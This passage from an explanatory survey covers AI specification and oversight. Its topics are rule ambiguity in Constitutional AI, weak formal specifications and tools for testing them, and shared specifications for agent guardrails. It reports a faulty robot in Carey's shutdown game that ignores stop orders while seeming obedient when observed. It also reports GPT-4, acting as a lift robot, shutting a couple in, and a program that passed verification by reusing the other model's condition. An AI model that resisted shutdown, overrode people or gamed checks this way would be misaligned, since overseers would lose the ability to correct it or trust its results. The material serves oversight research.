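The robot's probability for the first shape rises only from 20 to 33 percent, so it still expects the second shape and puts its block on top. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, so it builds the second shape whatever the person does.

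Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat a person's actions as deliberate signals. A block on top would rule out the first shape, so a person who wanted the second shape and knew the robot was watching would put the block on top. If the person puts it on the side instead, they must want the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning is optimal for fully rational players in games where people can signal every goal without penalty, and they checked it on the block example.

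The robot can still misread people who are not signalling. Someone who wants the second shape and ignores the robot will start with a side block half the time, and the robot will then confidently build the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even if the model is inaccurate, their robot responds more readily to people's actions, which gives people more control. That control helps only if people know which action to use for the shape they want.

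The machine can also have the wrong formula for what the person wants. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a risky action is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, and a safe action is worth 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. In one robot out of ten, a sign error makes the risky action appear to be worth 54 instead of −50 when θ = 1. Such a robot always takes the risky action, because it seems better than the safe one whatever θ is. Telling the robot to shut down doesn't help, since it values being off at 0.

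A faulty robot therefore loses 50 points in 5 percent of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. A game can earn at most 2 points, so people would do better not to play. Proofs that uncertain machines defer to people assume that the machine draws correct conclusions about θ and reward. Here the robot can learn about θ from the human's instructions, but the fault is in a formula that the robot treats as certain.

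Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown commands raises the average result to 0.9, because people can then stop the faulty robots. The average becomes negative again if the robot can reach its goal without passing through a state where the button works. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes even a correct robot switch itself off. Carey concludes that uncertainty about values is no substitute for a working shutdown button, and prefers safeguards that depend on one small, verified part of the system.

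When θ = 0, the human recommends the risky action and both kinds of robot take it. An overseer who had watched only such games would have seen perfect obedience even from a robot that would ignore the first order to stop.

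## Testing and rewriting specifications

People can find and correct faults in the specification itself instead of leaving a system to infer what its developer meant. Researchers test rules written in ordinary language by looking for cases that different interpreters decide differently. They test formal specifications by looking for wrong results that the specification accepts and correct results that it rejects.

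### Measuring disagreement about a rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot running a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 shut them in the lift to keep them safe. It later released them, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good. A reader could defend either decision as what the law requires.

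Such differences affect Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written rules and developers train on its judgments. If the model takes "harm" to mean only physical harm in one case and includes hurt feelings in the next, the training data will be inconsistent.

He and colleagues measure how ambiguous a rule is by how much a set of "reasonable interpreters" disagree about it. For a conversation s, the disagreement is the entropy of their verdicts,

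D(s) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where P(y) is the proportion of interpreters who give verdict y, and the sum covers all the possible verdicts. When five judges decide whether an answer complies, a unanimous verdict gives 0, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. The maximum for a yes-or-no verdict is 1, when the interpreters split evenly.

The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and took 5,000 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat dataset. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged 1,000 of the conversations against every rule, and all 5,000 against the five most disputed rules.

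For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the conversations. They failed in more than 85 percent for two rules, one requiring answers to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment and the other requiring them to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Five judges tossing coins would fail to agree 94 percent of the time. But unanimity is a strict test, since a single dissent breaks it. If each judge independently departed from a shared reading in 13 percent of conversations, the five would lack a unanimous verdict in half of them.

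The stress test of model specifications used requests designed to provoke conflict, but this study used everyday conversations, many of which probably had little to do with the rule in question. If a user asks for a pancake recipe, a strict judge could fail the recipe because it doesn't indicate a desire for humanity's benefit, while a lenient one could pass it because nothing in it conflicts with the rule. He et al. point out that Constitutional AI has no separate step for deciding whether a rule applies.

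Anthropic wrote the rules for choosing the better of two answers, and the researchers turned them into requirements for a single answer, which may have added to the disagreement. A judge can often tell which of two answers is more cautious without deciding how much caution is enough.

### Prescribing a method of interpretation

Courts limit disagreement over a statute partly by following accepted methods of interpretation. He et al. wrote 12 methods based on legal ones and told all five judge models to use the same one. Models using the "narrow" method, which resembles legal textualism, keep closely to a rule's words, while those using the "broad" method, which resembles purposivism, also consider its aim. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, but most leaned towards narrow readings of certain rules, such as one against offending non-western cultural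 traditions.

The researchers tried each method on the five rules that caused the most disagreement among the judges. For every rule, using no method produced the highest entropy or close to it. Many methods helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about benefiting humanity.

Allowing fewer methods can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues reason that it cannot. If ten of the 12 methods lead to one verdict and two lead to the other, the entropy is 0.65. Allowing only four methods, two for each verdict, raises it to 1. Prescribing a single method avoids this problem if the judges apply it in the same way, but someone still has to choose the method. Judges who all read the rule narrowly would agree that Fuller's war memorial cannot stand in the park, even though the people who wrote the rule probably did not want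 to exclude it.

### Rewriting the rule

The second remedy changes the wording of the rules and keeps the interpreters the same. This time the researchers used one judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, and gave it each of the 12 methods in turn to create 12 interpreters. They chose the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most.

In the simpler of two procedures, a smaller model reads a rule and three conversations on which the interpreters disagreed, then writes ten revised versions of the rule. The version with the lowest average entropy on a set of difficult conversations goes into the next round. The process ends after ten rounds, or sooner if a round lowers the entropy by less than 0.01. The other procedure uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the smaller model for lowering the entropy and penalizes it for changing too many characters of the original.

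The table gives the best revisions, with their average entropy on the 5,000 conversations, none of which the researchers had used to develop them.

| Original: the answer must... | Revision: the answer must... | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
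| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Not contain anything that violates it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 → 0.016 |

Seven people compared the originals with the revisions, and for each of these five rules a majority found no substantial change in meaning. But the first three revisions replace something an answer must do with something it must not do. Suppose a pupil asks for a factual summary of how Roman slavery worked. A neutral summary does not discourage or oppose slavery, so it arguably breaks the original rule, but it complies with the revision. He and colleagues themselves cite this rule as one whose meaning shifted. (Their discussion swaps the original and the revision.)

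Agreement among interpreters therefore does not show that a rule now expresses what its writers meant. The people who wrote the slavery rule may have wanted neutral summaries or condemnation, and the procedure chose between these without consulting them. Entropy is also zero whenever all interpreters pass an answer or all fail it. The easiest way to lower it may be to write a rule that almost every answer satisfies, but such a rule would have almost no effect on training.

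The penalty for changing characters does little to prevent such rewrites, because inserting the word "not" changes very few characters. The 12 interpreters were also the same model given different instructions, so other models might still disagree about the new wording.

He et al. acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent, and that people sometimes value ambiguity. Legislatures leave committee reports and debates that help courts work out what a law was for, but Constitutional AI has no such record of how its rules came about. A developer could create one by deciding the correct verdict for each conversation on which the old and new versions of a rule disagree, and publishing those decisions with the rule.

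### A sorting specification that accepts wrong answers

In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, programmers write a formal specification alongside the program. A verifier then tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every possible input.

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in order:

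out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j.

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order. The verifier would accept it. Adding requirements one at a time excludes some wrong programs but not others, as the table shows for the input [3, 1, 3].

| The specification requires | A wrong output it accepts |
|---|---|
| Numbers in order | [ ] |
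| Also the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Also the same distinct values as the input | [1, 1, 3] |
| Numbers in order, each appearing as often as in the input | None |

The last specification is enough for plain numbers. But if the program has to sort customers' orders by date, a similar specification doesn't determine how to arrange orders from the same day. The user may want them in the sequence they arrived, or may not care.

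Language models write weak specifications of this kind, and experts can miss the weakness. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) examines a specification GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and to appear only once, but it did not require the result to include every shared element. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], it therefore accepted [4] as well as the right answer, [4, 5]. The researchers who built the dataset had labelled this specification strong. They had given the same label to a specification for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, which accepted any number at least as large as the true difference.

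### Testing with right and wrong outputs

Lahiri found these faults by testing the specifications themselves, before considering any program. The method starts with inputs whose correct outputs are known, and the specification has to accept all of them. The tester then alters the outputs, for instance by dropping an element from a list or adding a random amount to a number, and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects:

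score = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried.

The specification for shared elements scored 0.6, on a scale where a specification that accepted everything would score 0. Lahiri's program could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the dataset. With a few exceptions, those that experts had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it.

This works only if the examples are correct. Several specifications in the dataset failed because someone had miscopied an expected output, for example writing 25 instead of 125 for the cube of 5. The altered outputs also need to resemble mistakes that programs make, since a specification may reject random changes but accept a common error.

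Correct examples can convey part of the intended meaning that the words leave out. One task was to "remove duplicates" from a list. GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each value, so [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] would become [1, 2, 3, 4]. The intended task was to remove every value that appeared more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Testing the specification on this list exposes the misunderstanding.

A tester without any examples can alter the program instead of its output. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that introduces small faults into a Dafny program and reruns the verifier. If an altered version still passes, the specification may be too weak to exclude the fault. A person has to check, because some alterations don't change what the program does. According to *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), the tool's evaluation covered 794 programs.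 The tool's developers examined 284 of the altered versions that passed, from 24 of the programs, and identified five weak specifications.

### Translation back into words and questions to the user

Few users can read a formal specification, so another method translates it back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original request. The translation can hide errors in the specification. A model that reads the first sorting specification might describe it as "returns the list in sorted order", because specifications that mention order are usually about sorting. That description would match the request even though the specification still accepts an empty list. *FORMALRX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of errors in machine-made formal statements, notes that back-translation can obscure errors in this way.

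Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Smith's point that no formal proof can establish what an author intended leads to the same conclusion. The practical problem is to learn as much as possible from a few questions to the user. In TiCoder, a language model writes several candidate programs from the user's request. The system then looks for inputs on which the programs produce different outputs, and asks the user whether one of those outputs is right.

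If a user requests a program that finds the elements two lists share, TiCoder might show them an example in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. A user who rejects the example has decided that the result should not contain repeats, and TiCoder discards the programs that return them. The user doesn't have to think of this case in advance or read any code. Approved examples can also serve as tests when someone changes the program later.

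In a study of 15 professional developers, the proportion who correctly judged whether AI-written code was right rose from 40 percent without TiCoder to 84 percent with it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. The method also depends on differences between the candidate programs. If they all reflect the same misreading of the request, there is no difference to prompt a question about it.

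### Agreement between two formal versions

Questions take up users' time, so some researchers look for other signs that a specification is correct. The simplest method is a vote, in which a model writes many specifications for the same task, a program groups those that are logically equivalent, and the largest group wins.

In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a task on which the vote selects an incorrect specification. The task is to return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications, five were correct, but eight shared an error that allowed −1 for every list. A program that wrongly returned −1 for some lists would therefore pass verification.

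Their alternative is to have the model write the specification in two formal notations that make it build the same idea in different ways. For each task, a program cuts ten of the model's initial attempts into fragments, which become the building blocks of the notations. It chooses the cuts so that each attempt can be written in both notations but has a different structure in each. The model then writes ten specifications in each notation. The system accepts a specification only if a solver can prove it equivalent to one in the other notation.

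Dai and colleagues compared this method with voting and with back-translation, in which a model puts a specification into words and then translates the words back into a formal specification, which has to match the original. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted at least 80 percent of the right outputs, rejected none of them, and caught every faulty program they tried. The solver could leave the remaining right outputs undecided. The table gives averages over three model settings. HumanEval+ consists of short programming tasks, and LiveCodeBench of harder competition problems.

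| Method | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that were correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 73% | 37% | 49% | 23% |
| Back-translation | 65% | 41% | 52% | 20% |
| Two notations | 30% | 58% | 9% | 48% |

Out of 100 HumanEval+ tasks, voting would accept a correct specification for roughly 27 and a wrong one for 46. The two notations would give about 17 correct and 13 wrong, and leave the other 70 tasks for someone to handle. If a wrong specification could let a dangerous program through, having fewer errors may be worth the extra work.

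Even so, about two-fifths of the accepted specifications for these short tasks were wrong. Using different notations made it only slightly less likely that two wrong specifications would share a mistake. On HumanEval+, 25 percent of pairs of wrong specifications in ordinary notation were equivalent, compared with 22 percent of pairs in different notations. The specifications in both notations come from the same initial attempts, so a misunderstanding common to most of those attempts can remain in both.

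*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested whether two models agreed on the numerical entry requirements of 96 clinical trials, such as limits on age or blood pressure. One model wrote a formal condition for who could take part. The other read the same text and wrote a program to decide who was eligible, without seeing the first model's limits. A verifier then checked whether the program met the condition. When GPT-4.1 mini did both tasks, the two versions agreed for 59.3 percent of the documents that allowed a comparison. The pair with the newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, agreed for only 34.4 percent.

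These figures probably overstate how often models misread a text by accident, because the two models had different instructions. The first had to follow the exact wording, while the second had to infer limits that the text implied. If a trial was open to "adults", the first might leave age out and the second might add a minimum age of 18. He and colleagues' narrow and broad methods differ in much the same way.

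Maji also found that verification can succeed without independent agreement. In an early version of the experiment, both models received the same list of limits, already extracted from the text, and the program passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. In the later version, one program passed because it called the first model's condition instead of computing eligibility separately. An overseer who relies on two models agreeing should therefore check what information they shared.

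Disagreement between specifications of the same task can be more informative than agreement. One task in Dai and colleagues' experiment was to decide whether a text contains a given word or any rotation of it (the word with letters moved from one end to the other). The task description did not cover an empty word. In one notation, eight of ten specifications required the answer "false" for an empty word, and in the other, all ten required "true". Both answers are reasonable, so a developer who sees the conflict can ask the user which one they want.

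### Finding and naming semantic errors

Reviewers can correct a specification faster if they know what kind of error it contains than if they know only that it is wrong. Wang and colleagues examined mathematical statements that models had translated into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and classified the errors into 28 categories in three groups.

Semantic errors change the mathematical content. Examples include confusing "for every" with "there exists", and confusing a limit that a quantity never exceeds with a maximum that it reaches, as in the specification for the largest difference. Constraint errors misstate the conditions under which a statement applies, for example by omitting the requirement that a number be positive. Implementation errors come from differences between Lean and ordinary mathematics. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so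 a formula that looks right on paper can have a different meaning in code.

All three kinds can pass Lean's checks. To train a model to find them, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 introduce errors into correct statements. On 7,030 test statements, the trained model, FormalRx-8B, correctly located the error in 75 percent of cases and wrote a correct replacement in 73 percent.

FormalRx-8B had an F1 score of 0.88 for detecting whether a statement was faulty at all. F1 combines the proportion of warnings that are right with the proportion of faulty statements that receive a warning. A program that called every statement faulty would still score about 0.86, because about three-quarters of the test statements were faulty. FormalRx-8B missed 16 percent of the faulty statements, and 7 percent of its warnings were wrong.

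The detector did much worse on errors nobody had introduced deliberately. On ConsistencyCheck, a collection of such errors from existing datasets, it missed 35 percent of the faulty statements, and 45 percent of its warnings were wrong. GPT-5 mini, which had no special training for the task, missed 32 percent and gave false warnings 18 percent of the time. At these rates, a detector can help a reviewer decide what to look at first, but statements without warnings still need checking.

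### One specification for the whole oversight system

Testing and correcting a specification has limited value if other parts of an oversight system use different versions of it. A company might have one definition of an acceptable action in the software that blocks bad actions, another in its test suite, and a third in the instructions for calling a human. Kumar and Jha propose writing the definition once, in a versioned specification, and generating the software, tests, and instructions from it.

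One example is an agent that books travel. Its specification lets it search for flights and hotels, caps its total charges per session, and requires the user to confirm any large payment within 60 seconds. It also lists the threat that an attacker may have planted instructions in the text of search results. A program converts the specification into checks that each action must pass before the agent can carry it out. The same clauses provide the criteria for evaluating the agent and the conditions for alerting a person.

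Kumar and Jha set out six principles for such specifications:

- People who know the subject, and not only specialists in formal methods, can write them.
- Specifications from different teams combine without contradicting or silently overriding one another.
- A term has the same meaning in every system that uses it.
- Authors assume that the agent or an outsider may try to break the rules.
- Every decision to allow or block an action can be traced to a clause.
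- Each specification has an owner and a process for changing it.

The main benefit is that people can trace errors. If the agent overspends, an investigator can look up the clause that allowed the payment, the version in force and the person who approved it. The owner can then correct the clause, which updates the action checks, the evaluation and the alerts together. Without version numbers, the investigator might not know which rule the system was using that day.

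The same arrangement spreads a mistaken meaning to every layer. Suppose a traveller has $1,000 for a whole trip, but the specification sets that amount as the limit for each session. On Monday the agent books a $900 flight, and on Tuesday, in a new session, it books an $800 hotel. The action checks allow both payments, the evaluation shows full compliance, and nobody receives an alert. If a separate team had written the evaluation, they might have added up the cost of the trip and noticed the overspending.

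Requiring all agents to use the same definition of a budget would spread the mistake to the others. Kumar and Jha acknowledge that specification errors will remain, and treat each incident as evidence that the specification needs revision. But someone has to notice the incident first, and in this example the system's own records contain no sign of one. At least one check should therefore use information from outside the specification, such as the traveller's opinion of the final bill.

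Kumar and Jha are building a prototype, CARMA, for agents that load data into company databases. They chose this field because engineers have well-established rules for it, such as keeping exactly one current record for each customer. Some parts of CARMA work and others are unfinished, and Kumar and Jha have published no measured results. The prototype is early evidence that developers can build such a system. No one has yet used it to test whether a shared specification catches more mistakes of meaning than it spreads.
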